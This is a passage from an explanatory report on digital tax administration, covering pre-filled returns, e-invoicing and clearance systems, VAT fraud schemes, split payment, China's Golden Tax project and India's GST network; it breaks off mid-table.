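South Africa's 98% and Hesse's 75% measure how many people left an assessment alone, not how many assessments were correct. When California posted ready-made returns to about 50,000 people a year between 2003 and 2005, only a fifth used one. Californians had to act to use the return, whereas South Africans and Hessians could accept an assessment by doing nothing. The groups differed in other ways too, but treating silence as acceptance probably explains much of the gap.

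People are also slow to correct a pre-filled figure. Goodman and colleagues describe a British online experiment by Fonseca and Grimshaw, in which taxpayers tended to pay too much when the figure was too high and too little when it was too low. Some other experiments suggest that people are less likely to correct an error in their own favour. In South Africa, many people who accept an assessment also receive a refund, which gives them a reason to be content with a figure they haven't checked. SARS paid out about 40 billion rand in refunds in the 2025 season.

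Uncorrected errors can cost people with low incomes a lot. Many German employees don't have to file a return, and if they don't, the tax their employer withheld is usually final. Suppose the first 12,000 euros of yearly income are tax-free and the rate above that is 20%. If someone works for four months at 2,500 euros a month, the employer withholds tax as if the job lasted all year. It treats 1,000 euros a month as tax-free and withholds 300 euros a month, or 1,200 in total. But the employee's income for the year is only 10,000 euros, so they owe nothing and can get the 1,200 euros back only by filing a return.

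Hauck and Wallossek estimate in *Automatische Einkommensteuererstattungen zur Entlastung niedriger Einkommen* that German employees who didn't file a return overpaid by at least 949 million euros in 2014, and they propose automatic refunds. The tax office already has the wage data it needs to assess these employees automatically, which would correct errors that now go unnoticed.

Income that no third party reports is harder to assess. It accounted for nearly all the evasion in the Danish audit experiment, and a draft can omit it even when it includes every figure the authority holds. The draft also shows the taxpayer what the authority knows. A study by Kotakorpi and Laamanen, cited by Goodman and colleagues, found that people in Finland who received pre-filled returns declared less income from sources that nobody else reported. They also claimed fewer of the deductions they had to enter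 themselves, and the average tax bill hardly changed.

South Africa's rule about rent has the same weakness. SARS excludes landlords from automatic assessment, but only if it knows they are landlords. An employee who lets out a room for cash and has never declared the income looks to SARS like any other employee. SARS sends an assessment based on the wages, the employee accepts it, and the case counts towards the 98%. To find out how often this happens, SARS would have to audit a random sample of those who accepted.

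## How do e-invoicing and real-time reporting work?

Employers' wage reports let a tax authority assess employees with little input from them. E-invoicing gives it similar information about each sale between firms. Under clearance, the strictest version, an invoice isn't valid until the authority's system has approved it. More than 50 countries had adopted some form of e-invoicing by the time *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) studied its effects in Peru. Peruvian firms issued more than 300 million invoices a year, far too many for officials to compare buyers' paper copies with sellers'.

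### One invoice under clearance

When the miller sells flour to the baker for 150 euros plus 30 euros of VAT, the miller's billing software writes the invoice as a structured file, with a labelled field for each VAT number, the date, the quantity of flour, the price and the tax. A scanned paper invoice contains the same facts, but a computer has to work out which number is which.

The software then adds a digital signature, a code it computes from the file's contents and a secret key that only the miller holds. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the VAT from 30 euros to 50, the check fails. Some systems, including Poland's, verify the sender at login instead of requiring a signature on every invoice.

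Next, the file goes to the tax authority's system for automatic checks. The system typically checks whether the file follows the required format, whether the VAT numbers exist, whether the VAT is calculated correctly (20% of 150 is 30), and whether the miller has used the same invoice number before. If a check fails, the system rejects the file and the miller has to correct it. Otherwise, the system adds a unique approval number and the time.

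The baker can now receive the invoice. In Italy, a central exchange forwards it to the buyer. Almost all Italian invoices have had to pass through this exchange since January 2019, according to *Digital VAT Reporting in the EU* (2025). In Poland, the buyer's software downloads the invoice from the central system.

Finally, the authority's system enters 30 euros of VAT due in the miller's tax account and an input credit of 30 euros in the baker's. The miller already has a credit of 20 euros for the wheat, so he or she owes 10 euros. If all of a firm's sales and purchases go through the system, the authority can draft the firm's VAT return.

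These checks all concern the document, so they can establish that the miller sent the invoice and that the sums are right, but not that a lorry delivered any flour.

### Reporting after the sale

Other countries let the miller send the invoice straight to the baker and report it afterwards. Spain has required large firms to report their invoices this way since 2017, generally within four days. Firms can keep trading if the tax authority's computers fail, whereas under clearance they might have to stop. But the authority can't block a suspicious invoice before it reaches the buyer.

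Shoppers usually get a receipt rather than an invoice. For these sales, many countries require online cash registers, which send each receipt or the day's total to the tax authority. France collects totals through the private platforms that also carry firms' invoices. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the French authority receives no personal information about customers.

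| System | When the authority gets the data | Can it block the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Before the invoice is valid | Yes |
| Reporting after issue | Minutes to days after the invoice | No |
| Online cash register | At the sale or the end of the day | Usually not |

Cash register data give the authority only the seller's side of the sale, though it can compare the bakery's receipts with its card payments.

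### Matching the buyer's claim with the seller's report

Suppose the miller and the baker each report their invoices after the sale. In March the baker claims input credits for three deliveries of flour, and the authority's software compares the claims with the miller's report.

| Invoice | VAT the miller reported | VAT the baker claimed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
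| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The software can find the missing 30 euros but can't identify who owes them. On invoice 2, the baker may have reported a purchase of 100 euros as 200, or the miller may have sold 200 euros of flour and reported half. The baker may have invented invoice 3, or the miller may have left it out or entered it in April by mistake. If the baker lied, the baker loses 30 euros of credit. If the miller lied, the credit is correct and the miller owes another 30 euros. Somebody has to check the delivery notes or bank transfers to find out.

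An authority can avoid this work by refusing credit for any sale the seller hasn't reported, as India broadly does. This protects revenue, but an honest baker loses the credit if the miller fails to report the sale.

Clearance prevents most of these mismatches. The miller and the baker have the same approved version of invoice 2, and invoice 3 brings no credit without an approval number. Clearance also stops sellers from giving the same invoice to more than one buyer, a fraud that Peruvian firms committed with paper invoices. The software still has to compare the approved invoices with the totals on each firm's VAT return, because a firm can enter a different figure there.

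### A sale with no invoice

If the miller sells the flour for cash without an invoice, and the baker sells the bread for cash without a receipt, the tax authority has no record of either sale to match. With honest invoices, the state would have collected 60 euros of VAT along the chain from farmer to household. The farmer still pays 20 euros of VAT on the wheat, but the miller claims that back against the VAT on other sales. The baker pays nothing, so the state loses the whole 60 euros.

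The baker gives up a 30-euro input credit by buying without an invoice, but avoids paying 60 euros of VAT on the bread. The VAT paper trail therefore works poorly when both firms are willing to hide the whole chain of sales.

The authority may still notice that the miller buys enough wheat for 1,000 sacks of flour but reports selling 700. That is a reason to visit the mill, since the miller may have sold the other 300 sacks to bakers for cash or may still have them in the storeroom.

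### An invoice with no sale

An invoice for a fake sale can still pass every check. A firm can register for VAT, bill a baker for flour that never existed, and send the tax authority a valid e-invoice. The baker's VAT claim then matches the firm's report, and the firm disappears before its VAT is due.

Missing-trader fraud can also involve real goods. A firm that sells goods to a firm in another EU country normally charges no VAT, and the buyer charges VAT when it resells them at home. Suppose an importer buys phones for 100,000 euros and sells them to a shop for 95,000 euros plus 19,000 euros of VAT. The importer receives 114,000 euros and vanishes without handing over the VAT, making a profit of 14,000 euros. The shop, which may be honest, has bought the phones for less than the importer paid and claims a credit for the 19,000 euros of VAT.

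If the shop exports the phones instead, it charges no VAT on the sale and the authority has to refund the 19,000 euros in cash. The phones can then go through the same scheme again, which is why this version is called carousel fraud.

Real-time data can reveal a fraud like this sooner. Under a paper system, the authority might not learn of the importer's sales until its VAT return is due, if it files one. Under clearance, the authority can see on the same day that a firm registered last month is selling phones worth 95,000 euros. It could then refuse to approve the invoice or withdraw the firm's right to issue invoices, but a genuine new wholesaler might look much the same to the authority.

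Evidence from Peru suggests that people who run firms involved in fraudulent transactions can easily abandon them. The tax authority ordered two groups of firms that auditors had caught in such transactions, 7,443 in all, to start e-invoicing. No more than 20% of either group did so, compared with more than 80% of the other firms that Bellon and colleagues examined. Most of the firms caught had become inactive.

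Some governments try to stop the importer from stealing VAT by making the buyer responsible for it, a rule known as the reverse charge. The importer charges the shop no VAT on the phones. The shop declares 19,000 euros of VAT and deducts the same amount, so it pays the tax authority no VAT on them until it sells them. But more of the tax then depends on the last firm in the chain, whose customers have little reason to report it.

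### Split payment

Under split payment, the customer's bank sends the VAT directly to the state instead of to the seller. When the baker pays the miller's invoice of 180 euros, the bank transfers 150 euros to the miller and 30 euros to the tax authority. An importer who plans to disappear with the VAT never receives it. If the VAT credit depends on the payment, a fake invoice is also useless for reclaiming VAT, because the baker has to send the state 20 euros to claim 20 euros back. The fake invoice could still inflate the bakery's costs and lower its tax on profit.

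The simple version leaves an honest miller short of cash. The miller owes only 10 euros after deducting the VAT on the wheat, but the bank has sent the state 30. The miller has to finance the other 20 euros until the authority returns them.

Peru has long used a similar but milder method. Buyers of certain goods and services pay a percentage of the price into a bank account in the supplier's name (Bellon, Chang and colleagues, 2019, *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*). Suppliers can use the money to pay their taxes.

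Brazil plans to use split payment much more widely under a law of January 2025, as part of a reform that replaces several sales taxes with a federal and a regional VAT. In the main version, the payment system checks the seller's tax position before dividing the money, so in the miller's case it would send the state only 10 euros. A simplified version would take a preset percentage of sales to consumers. The law also generally lets buyers claim a credit only once the tax on the purchase has been paid.

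For most Brazilian firms, 2026 is a trial year. Their invoices show the new taxes at a combined rate of 1%, but firms that meet the reporting rules don't have to pay them. Under the timetable that officials described in 2025, split payment would begin in 2027 as an option for sales between businesses, and the new taxes would fully replace the old ones by 2033. Brazil has the law and a design, but no results yet from split payment at national scale. Split payment won't collect the tax on the miller's cash sales, because no bank handles those payments.

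### Small firms in Peru reported more

Peru's tax authority introduced e-invoicing in waves, so Bellon and colleagues could measure its effect by comparing firms that had reached their deadline with similar firms that had not yet reached theirs. Their main sample covered about 53,000 firms, which paid 85% of Peru's domestic VAT. They followed each firm's tax records by quarter and adjusted for its existing growth trend.

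In the first year, the mandate raised firms' reported sales by 7.4% and their VAT liabilities (the tax owed before using old credits) by 8.2%. The number of workers rose by only 1.6%, so most of the increase in sales probably came from sales that firms had previously hidden. The effect came mainly from firms with yearly sales below about $3 million.

| First-year effect | Reported sales | VAT liabilities | VAT paid |
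|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium firms | +10.6% | +11.6% | +19.6% |
| Large firms | +3.8% | No clear change | −10.9% |
| All firms | +7.4% | +8.2% | No clear change |

Construction firms, which had a poor compliance record, reported 24% more sales. Hotels and restaurants reported no increase. Many of their customers are households, which cannot claim a tax credit from an invoice.

The difference between tax owed and tax paid comes largely from old credits. Most Peruvian firms can't get a cash refund when their input credits exceed the VAT on their sales, so they carry the excess forward. About a third of the firms held such credits when the study period began and could use them to cover the extra VAT. Bellon and colleagues calculated that the reform raised total VAT liabilities by 6.7% in its first year while actual payments fell by 3.1%. The gap should be partly temporary, since a firm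 can use each credit only once, and payments were clearly higher by the fourth quarter after the deadline.

Reported purchases also rose, by 5.5%, although the authority had hoped e-invoicing would reduce false claims. Bellon and colleagues think firms were now recording genuine purchases that they used to make off the books. This is plausible, but firms in Ecuador reported higher costs when the authority found their missing sales, and some Peruvian firms may have done the same.

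The effect might have been larger if the authority had used the data. During the years of the study it didn't significantly change how it chose firms to check, so firms were responding to what they thought it might do. The main sample left out firms caught in fraudulent transactions, the smallest firms and those that had never registered, so the estimates provide little evidence about fake-invoice firms or the informal economy. Some firms also stopped reporting sales after the authority announced the mandate, perhaps because they feared exposure or couldn't afford to switch.

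### A weak result in Rwanda and a mixed one in Italy

In *E-invoicing, Tax Audits and VAT Compliance*, Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2024) used all of Rwanda's tax filings from 2012 to 2019. They found that firms paid only slightly more VAT after adopting e-invoicing, because they seemed to adjust their expenses to keep their payments low. The effect was much larger among audited firms, since the invoice data made audits more effective. E-invoicing may therefore complement auditors' work more than it replaces it.

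Italy's government reported larger gains. It estimated that the mandate improved VAT compliance by about 2 billion euros and raised 580 million euros in additional direct taxes, according to VATupdate's *European Commission authorizes Italy to apply mandatory B2B e-invoicing* (2021). Officials also recovered 945 million euros in 2019 by finding and stopping false VAT credits. Italy needed EU permission to continue the mandate, so it had a reason to present the results favourably.

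The VAT gap, the share of VAT due that the state fails to collect, fell in Italy from nearly 20% in 2020 to 14.5% in 2022, according to sharedserviceslink's *EU VAT gap data reinforces the case for e-invoicing and digital reporting*. For the same amount of tax due, that would raise revenue by about 7%. E-invoicing probably explains only part of the fall. The 2 billion euros that Italy attributed to it was about 2% of the country's yearly VAT. The effect may have grown after the first year, as it did in Peru, but people were also paying by card more often, and the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures.

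The evidence on cross-border fraud is better. When goods travel from Germany to Italy, Germany records an export and Italy should record an import. A missing trader often leaves the import out, so Heinemann and Stiller used the gap between the two records to estimate fraud. The gap narrowed significantly after Italy introduced e-invoicing. Their results also suggest that fraudsters moved to similar products and drove honest traders out of the market. A seller who keeps the VAT can offer phones below cost, which an honest wholesaler can't match.

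### European mandates in late 2026

In March 2025, the EU adopted a package of VAT reforms called VAT in the Digital Age. From July 2030, firms that sell to firms in other EU countries will have to issue e-invoices, generally within ten days of the sale, and report the data to their tax authority. National authorities will share the data through a central EU system. At present, firms report these sales in periodic summaries, which can give a missing trader weeks or months to disappear. Countries with older domestic reporting systems have until 2035 to align them with the EU rules.

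The package already allows governments to require e-invoices for domestic sales without the special permission Italy needed. Poland, Belgium and France have domestic mandates in force, but their tax authorities receive different information.

Poland's clearance system, KSeF, became compulsory for the largest firms on 1 February 2026 and for nearly all businesses on 1 April. Shortly before the April deadline, Infor.pl's *KSeF dla małych firm już za chwilę. Wielu przedsiębiorców nie jest gotowych* reported that many small firms weren't ready. Firms sent more than 150 million documents in the first few weeks, according to Infor.pl's *KSeF*. Many had trouble logging in and giving staff the right permissions, but the system was more stable after half a year, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Pół roku KSeF. System działa stabilniej, ale przedsiębiorców czekają kolejne zmiany*.

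The smallest Polish firms join KSeF on 1 January 2027. From then on, a firm that pays another VAT-registered firm by bank transfer will have to quote the invoice's KSeF number, according to eGospodarka.pl's *7 zmian w KSeF od 1 stycznia 2027 r*. This should make it easier to check whether anyone paid for the goods on an invoice, though two firms colluding in a fraud can also send money back and forth. The government is working on postponing penalties until 2028.

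Belgium has required e-invoices between VAT-registered firms since 1 January 2026. Firms normally send them over Peppol, an international network that connects their software, and the tax authority doesn't receive a copy. Belgium plans to add near-real-time reporting in 2028. Until then, the mandate mainly makes invoices easier for firms to process and for auditors to search. Leclerc (2026) writes in *Facturation électronique obligatoire dès septembre 2026* that Belgium missed its deadline despite being well prepared. Leclerc presumably means that firms weren't ready, since the legal duty began on schedule.

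France's e-invoicing mandate began on 1 September 2026. All firms must now be able to receive e-invoices. Large and intermediate-sized companies must also issue them, according to Entreprendre Service Public's *Electronic invoicing is effective since September 1st, 2026!* (2026). Small and medium-sized firms must start issuing them in September 2027. Firms send invoices through state-approved private platforms, which pass data to the tax authority. The government had planned a free public alternative but dropped it in October 2024.

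Many firms were late. In July only 2 million of the nearly 10 million businesses affected had reported having a platform, according to *Mise en œuvre de la facturation électronique pour les entreprises*, a written question to the minister from the Socialist deputy Marie-José Allemand. Boursorama's *Entreprises* (2026) reports that 58% of firms that had declared VAT the previous year had used one by the first day of the mandate. The second figure is much higher partly because it leaves out businesses too small to declare VAT. The government promised to tolerate latecomers until 2027.

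French firms had exchanged about 50 million invoices by late November, against a goal of more than 3 billion, according to a software executive cited in *Facture électronique* (Ducellier, 2026). The total should rise when smaller firms also have to issue e-invoices. Some invoices were still not reaching buyers because of wrong addresses and poor communication between platforms, though *Facturation électronique* (Legouge, 2026) reports that the rate of such incidents was falling. A lost invoice can delay payment, which is a serious problem for a small supplier.

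In early November the deputies also voted to exempt small and medium-sized businesses, which make up most of the firms under the mandate. The vote lost its effect a day later, when they rejected the whole 2027 budget (Legouge, 2026, *Ces entreprises ont failli échapper à la facturation électronique*). At the end of the month the Senate rejected several other proposals, including a moratorium and an exemption for small invoices (Legouge, 2026, *Auto-entrepreneurs*). The French administration expects the system to eventually bring in an extra 2 to 3 billion euros a year. If France resembles Peru, much of that will have to come from the small firms that the deputies voted to exempt.

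## What has China's Golden Tax project changed?

China began comparing VAT invoices by computer in 1994, more than thirty years before France's mandate. Its Golden Tax project started as an attempt to catch forged invoices and now covers every national tax. The project made one kind of fraud, forging purchase invoices, much harder, which probably raised a lot of revenue. But China still recruits more than 20,000 tax officials a year.

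### From handwriting to encrypted invoices

When China introduced VAT nationwide in 1994, sellers wrote invoices by hand, with carbon copies. Each month, firms took their invoices to the local tax office, where an official worked out the tax on sales and subtracted the input credits. A firm could lower its bill by altering the amount on a purchase invoice, inventing a purchase, or claiming credit for a cancelled one. To catch this, an official had to find the seller's copy, which might be in another province.

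*Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2018) puts China's audit rate in 2000 at about 18%, compared with about 1% in the United States. But auditors often couldn't prove that an invoice was false, so firms rarely faced legal penalties.

The government tried to computerise the checks within months of introducing the tax. *Technological Adoption and Taxation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in 50 cities. Typists entered firms' invoices into a central database, so auditors could look up an invoice by its number instead of searching for the paper copy. The pilot failed for two reasons. The typists made mistakes, which looked the same as fraud when the computer compared two records. Firms in pilot cities could also still invent purchases from suppliers in other cities, because the database had no invoices from there. The government ended the pilot in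 1996.

The second phase, which began in 2001, no longer relied on typists. Each firm put a smart card into its computer, and the card turned seven facts about a sale, including the date, the value, the VAT and both firms' tax numbers, into an encrypted 84-digit code. The seller printed the code on the invoice. Like a digital signature, it revealed altered amounts, and an invented invoice had no valid code. The government first required the codes for sales above 100,000 yuan, then in 2002 for those above 10,000 yuan, and from January 2003 for all sales that used VAT invoices.

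A national database of invoices opened in July 2001, but it's unclear how soon officials used it. Officials in two provinces told Fan and colleagues that they had been able to enforce the law with it that year. Officials elsewhere, and at the central tax office, wouldn't confirm when they had started. Much of the early effect may therefore have come from invoices that were hard to forge, rather than from matching buyers' claims with sellers' reports.

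Official figures show a steep fall in fraud. By one count, the share of false invoices fell from 0.22% in January 2001 to 0.02% in December. By another, it fell from 8.51% in February 2001 to 0.062% in August 2002. The starting figures are a month apart but differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the two counts must measure different things. Both come from the administration that ran the project. Neither would include genuine invoices issued for sales that never happened.

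Firms also had other ways to evade the tax. They could buy real invoices on a black market, supplied by customers who had no use for the credit. They could forge receipts for farm produce, transport and scrap, which the new system didn't encrypt. And a whole chain of firms could still trade in cash.

### How much revenue did the second phase raise?

Fan and colleagues compared industries, because the reform applied to the whole country and left no firms outside the new system to use as a comparison. In China at the time, a manufacturer could deduct the VAT on materials but got no credit for wages, rent or machinery. A sugar mill with sales of 100 million yuan typically had about 24 million yuan of costs and profit that it couldn't deduct, while a cigarette factory with the same sales had about 60 million. At a VAT rate of 17%, the mill owed roughly 4 million yuan and the factory 10 million.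 The factory therefore had more to gain from inventing purchases, so if the new invoices stopped this, its VAT payments should have risen more than the mill's.

The data came from a yearly survey of manufacturers with sales above 5 million yuan, covering 1998 to 2007. Staff from the statistics bureau copied the figures from firms' books, and the tax authority couldn't use them against the firms. Fan and colleagues classified the industries using national production statistics from 1997, before the reform.

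After 2001, VAT payments rose more in industries with few deductible costs. The increase came from smaller deductions, and reported sales didn't rise. This is what one would expect if firms had been exaggerating their purchases and the new invoices made that harder.

The best-known result is that the reform accounts for about 13.7% of the growth in VAT between 1998 and 2007. Fan and colleagues estimated that a firm in an average industry paid 250,000 yuan a year more in VAT than a firm in the industry with the most deductible costs. They write that the average firm's yearly VAT bill grew by 1.826 million yuan over the decade, and 250,000 is 13.7% of that. The method assumes the reform didn't affect the industry with the most deductible costs, so the true effect was probably larger.

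The percentage is also less precise than it looks. A chart in the same paper shows the average firm's VAT rising from only about 1.3 million to 2.2 million yuan, converted from dollars. The same 250,000 yuan would be about 29% of that smaller increase.

An earlier version of the study, revised in 2020, estimated that the reform contributed 27.1% of all VAT revenue and 12.9% of all government revenue between 2002 and 2007. These are shares of revenue rather than of revenue growth, and they come from a sample of firms that operated throughout the period, whereas the later version includes firms that opened or closed. The two versions' estimates therefore aren't directly comparable, but both are large for a change in how firms print invoices.

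The earlier version also found that the gain was greatest in 2003–2005 and then shrank, although the fall was too small to be statistically clear. Fan and colleagues think the gain shrank because firms became smaller. Firms that used to cheat now paid more VAT, and over several years they could respond by buying fewer materials and producing less. If firms had instead learned to forge purchases again, their deductions should have recovered, but they kept falling. A firm that moved some of its trade off the books would also report lower sales and purchases, but it would have no VAT reason to report fewer workers, and reported employment fell too.

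More awkwardly, the versions disagree about which industries were most affected. The economists' 2018 summary, *The dynamic effects of computerised VAT invoices on Chinese manufacturing firms*, says it was those with many deductible inputs, because auditors had previously paid them less attention. The later versions say it was those with few. Each version reports that VAT rose most in the group it calls most affected, which is hard to reconcile unless the summary misdescribed its own measure. The official fraud figures and the fall in deductions still suggest a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

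### From invoices to data about the whole firm

The third phase began with a pilot in Chongqing in 2013 and went nationwide in 2016. It brought all taxes and taxpayers onto one national platform, so an official could see a firm's VAT alongside its other taxes. The fourth phase, which began in 2021 or 2022 depending on the source, added information from outside the tax system.

| Phase | Years | Main data added |
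|---|---|---|
| First | 1994–1996 | Typed records of VAT invoices in 50 cities; some shops' cash register records |
| Second | From 2001 | Encrypted VAT invoices from the whole country |
| Third | From 2013 | All taxes and all taxpayers, on one platform |
| Fourth | From 2021 or 2022 | Social security payments, firms' owners and managers, other agencies' records, fully digital invoices |

China's official invoice, the fapiao, has a fully digital version that needs no smart card or paper. Much as under clearance, a national platform numbers each invoice and records it in the online tax accounts of the buyer and seller. The digital fapiao spread from pilots in Shanghai, Guangdong and Inner Mongolia in December 2021 to an official nationwide launch on 1 December 2024, according to Zhou and Bao's *E-Invoicing in China*. *China Issued Over USD63.8 Trillion in E-Invoices Last Year* (Chen, 2026)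 reports that firms issued 19 billion e-invoices in 2025, which made up 91% of all invoices and 98% of their value.

The digital fapiao makes it harder to cheat on tax by cancelling sales. Once a buyer has marked an invoice for an input credit, the seller can cancel it only if both firms confirm the cancellation on the platform and the buyer gives back the credit.

Software also limits how much a firm can invoice each month. In one example from the State Taxation Administration, a new company starts August with a limit of 7.5 million yuan. By 20 August it has issued invoices for 6 million, so the software checks it for signs of risk, finds none and raises the limit to 9 million. If a company needs 12 million, it has to apply to its local tax office, where an official decides. The software can also cut a risky firm's limit, in another example from 7.5 million to 2.5 million.

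Firms that file monthly face another restriction. In August, such a firm can use only what is left of its July invoice limit until it has filed its July VAT return and the return has passed a comparison with its invoices. This makes it harder for a fake-invoice firm to issue a huge number of invoices and disappear. But at the 13% VAT rate on most goods, a firm that issued invoices for 7.5 million yuan before disappearing would still give its customers 975,000 yuan in false credits.

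### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A new VAT law took effect on 1 January 2026, replacing regulations that dated from the 1990s. One change gives small firms less room to negotiate with local officials. Small firms pay VAT at a low rate on their sales, without input credits, until their sales pass a threshold and they have to switch to the ordinary system. Under the old rules, some firms delayed the switch by up to four months by registering late and consulting the local tax office, according to DLA Piper's *Key Changes in the New Implementation Regulations* (2026). They now have to switch in the same tax period in which their sales pass the threshold.

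Other parts of the law still need judgement. A builder who supplies both labour and materials pays 9% on the whole contract if it is mainly for construction, while materials sold separately are taxed at 13%. Software can read the price of the materials from the invoice, but someone has to decide whether the contract is mainly for construction.

Online platforms are the main new source of data. Since October 2025 they have had to report their merchants' identities and revenue every quarter, and about 8,200 platforms were doing so in early 2026, according to China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors. Tax offices first remind merchants who declared too little to correct their returns, and take formal action only if they don't. The number of merchants paying tax rose by 32%, according to Caixin's *China Intensifies Crackdown on Illicit Local Tax Incentives* (2026), though that figure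 doesn't show how much they paid.

For larger companies, the system compares tax returns with many other records, including customs declarations, bank transfers, social insurance and electricity use, according to Glenn DeSouza, a tax adviser in Shanghai, in Bloomberg's *How AI Powers China’s Golden Tax System, Audits, Transfer Pricing* (2026). A factory that reports low production but uses a lot of electricity may be hiding sales. The software gives the official in charge of a company a list of 25 to 40 possible problems, with the reasons for each. Only a few turn out to matter, so most of the official's work is finding out which ones.

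The authority also blocks some invoices as firms try to issue them, such as when a firm sells goods that don't match anything it has bought. To judge whether a sale is genuine, the authority compares what Chinese officials call the four flows: the contract, the goods or services, the payment and the invoice. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *China Monthly Tax Brief*, report that guidance published in April 2026 requires all four to be consistent and lists 28 practices to avoid.

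If a miller invoices a baker for flour, the contract should name the same two firms, the flour should go from the mill to the bakery, and the money should go the other way. To pass this test, a fake-invoice firm would have to forge more than an invoice. But honest businesses can fail it too, because in a large corporate group one company may sign the contract, another deliver the goods and a third receive the money. Some fraudsters also forge the other records. Tax officials now work with police, customs and banks on export fraud that involves fake companies, shipments and customs forms. According to the tax administration, fraudulent export refunds came to more than 10 billion yuan in 2025.

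The tax data cover little of the money people hold abroad. Bloomberg's *China Intensifies Tax Crackdown on Offshore Wealth* (2026) reports that local authorities have some idea of who has such money but know little about the amounts, so they ask people to declare the income themselves.

Investigations of individuals raise little money directly. In the first eleven months of 2025, officials investigated 1,818 people with high incomes or large fortunes, including celebrities and online influencers, and recovered about 1.52 billion yuan. That is roughly 840,000 yuan each, but less than 0.01% of the 17.6 trillion yuan in tax receipts that China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reported for the year. The cases may still deter others. In April 2026 the tax administration announced an operation with other government departments against celebrities, livestreamers and the jewellery and cosmetic-treatment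 trades, according to *China to intensify tax evasion crackdown for high-risk groups* (Ren, 2026).

Total tax receipts rose by only 0.8% in 2025. Falling prices and a weak property market held them down, so the figure is poor evidence of whether the fourth phase works. Nobody has yet measured the fourth phase's effect on revenue the way Fan and colleagues did for the second phase.

### The officials who remain

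During the years that Fan and colleagues studied, the number of tax officials stayed at about 26,000 per province, or roughly 800,000 across 31 provinces. Tax revenue meanwhile rose from 12.6% of gross domestic product in 2000 to 16.9% in 2007. So the second phase seems to have helped the same number of officials collect more tax, rather than allowing the government to employ fewer.

China's tax system is still hiring heavily. It plans to recruit 24,013 people through the civil service exam for 2027, two-thirds of all posts on offer, according to Radio Free Asia's *中国公务员招录总量缩减 但有省份税务系统逆势增招* (2026). The plan for 2026 was to hire 25,004, the largest intake in more than ten years according to Finance Director Europe, which cited the *Financial Times*.

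Many of these new hires replace officials who joined in the 1980s and are now retiring, according to an education expert cited in Caixin's *Tax Hiring Surges as China Cuts Government Job Openings for First Time Since 2019* (2025). If the workforce is still around 800,000 and an official works for 35 years, about 23,000 leave each year. Hiring 24,000 would then keep the total roughly constant, even though software issues, numbers and checks nearly all invoices.

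宋 (2026) reports in *13省份国考税务岗招录人数均破千* that almost 80% of the tax posts for 2027 are in counties and urban districts. A public finance professor quoted there says that tax offices need people who understand AI, but that the offices also have more work because the government has given them many non-tax charges to collect. In Hunan province, most of the 1,000 recruits will be junior enforcement officers who collect taxes, help taxpayers and carry out inspections, according to *湖南招1174人！2027年度国考开始报名，湖南地区岗位速览* (周, 2026).

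### Local tax breaks and central control

Local governments want the jobs and investment that new companies bring, and they can attract those companies with tax breaks that national law doesn't allow. DeSouza writes that local governments have encouraged companies to apply for high-tech status, which cuts the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15%, including some that may not have spent enough on research to qualify. The Golden Tax system now flags doubtful claims, and officials examine the research project by project.

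Tibet offers tax reductions that attracted companies with little more than an address there. Under rules announced in May 2026, a company must have its premises, accounts, assets and some of its staff in Tibet to qualify. A firm with fewer than ten employees, for example, needs at least three who have paid into Tibet's social insurance for six months or more. The tax authority can check those payments by computer, but a company could meet this requirement and still do no real work there. Officials will verify every new company that claims the reduction and a sample of existing ones.

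The central government has also made it harder for local governments to compete for the same tax. Since the end of 2024, tax on the sale of certain restricted shares has gone to the place where the listed company is based, not where the broker is, so sellers gain less by choosing a broker in a town that offers a rebate.

The second phase of the Golden Tax project replaced the typists and much of the manual matching of invoices. The larger change since then is that software lets the central government see more of what local tax offices do and gives it more control over them. When invoices were on paper, a local office could overlook a false one and officials in Beijing had little chance of noticing. Now the invoice is in a national database, and a national system sets the firm's invoicing limit. A merger in 2018 had already combined the separate central and local tax offices into one network,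 mainly under the national tax administration.

Detecting unlawful tax breaks hasn't been enough to stop them. Xinhua's *China steps up tax compliance to foster unified national market* (2026) reports that a disciplinary rule forbids local tax offices to take part in them or overlook them. The rule would probably be unnecessary if the software prevented these breaks. In 2025 the national administration found 389 leads on suspected violations and sent them to local tax bureaus to investigate, so it had to rely on the same kind of office whose conduct it was trying to correct.

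## What has India's GST network changed?

The goods and services tax (GST) is India's VAT. In July 2017 it replaced 17 central and state taxes and 13 smaller levies, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Nine Years of GST* (2026), a government overview. On a sale within one state, the central government and the state each charge half the tax. On a sale between states, the central government charges a single combined tax, and the state where the goods are finally consumed gets the state share.

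This only works if the states share their records, because a factory in Delhi that buys steel from a dealer in Punjab claims an input credit for tax on a sale made in another state. India set up one company, the Goods and Services Tax Network, to run the computer system for all its governments, so it avoided the gaps in coverage that had undermined China's pilot in the 1990s. Private financial institutions at first owned 51% of the company, according to India's national auditor, the CAG (2018). The central government now owns half and the states own the rest.

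The number of registered taxpayers rose from 6.65 million in 2017 to 16.5 million in May 2026. GST brought in about 22.3 trillion rupees before refunds in the year to March 2026. Firms had uploaded 26.9 billion invoices by the end of 2025, according to *VAT/GST in the age of AI and Digital Transformation*, a presentation by an official of the central indirect tax board (Agrawal, 2026).

### One sale through the system

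Suppose a dealer in Punjab sells steel to a bicycle factory in the same state for 100,000 rupees plus 18% GST. The 18,000 rupees of tax is split equally between the central government and Punjab.

Dealers with yearly sales above 50 million rupees first send each invoice to a registration portal, which checks it and returns a unique registration number and a signed code that a phone can scan. An invoice without the number isn't valid, so India has a form of clearance for these firms. Smaller firms issue invoices without registering them.

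Next, the dealer needs an electronic permit called an e-way bill because the consignment is worth more than 50,000 rupees. The dealer enters the invoice, the destination and the lorry's number plate, and the portal issues the permit without an official's approval. Inspectors can stop the lorry and compare its load with the permit.

The following month, the dealer files a statement listing each sale to a registered firm. The portal uses such statements to draft the factory's credit statement, which shows the 18,000 rupees. Each firm then files a summary return and pays what it owes after subtracting its credits.

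| Step | Usual timing | What the software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice registration | At the sale | Larger firms need a number for a valid invoice |
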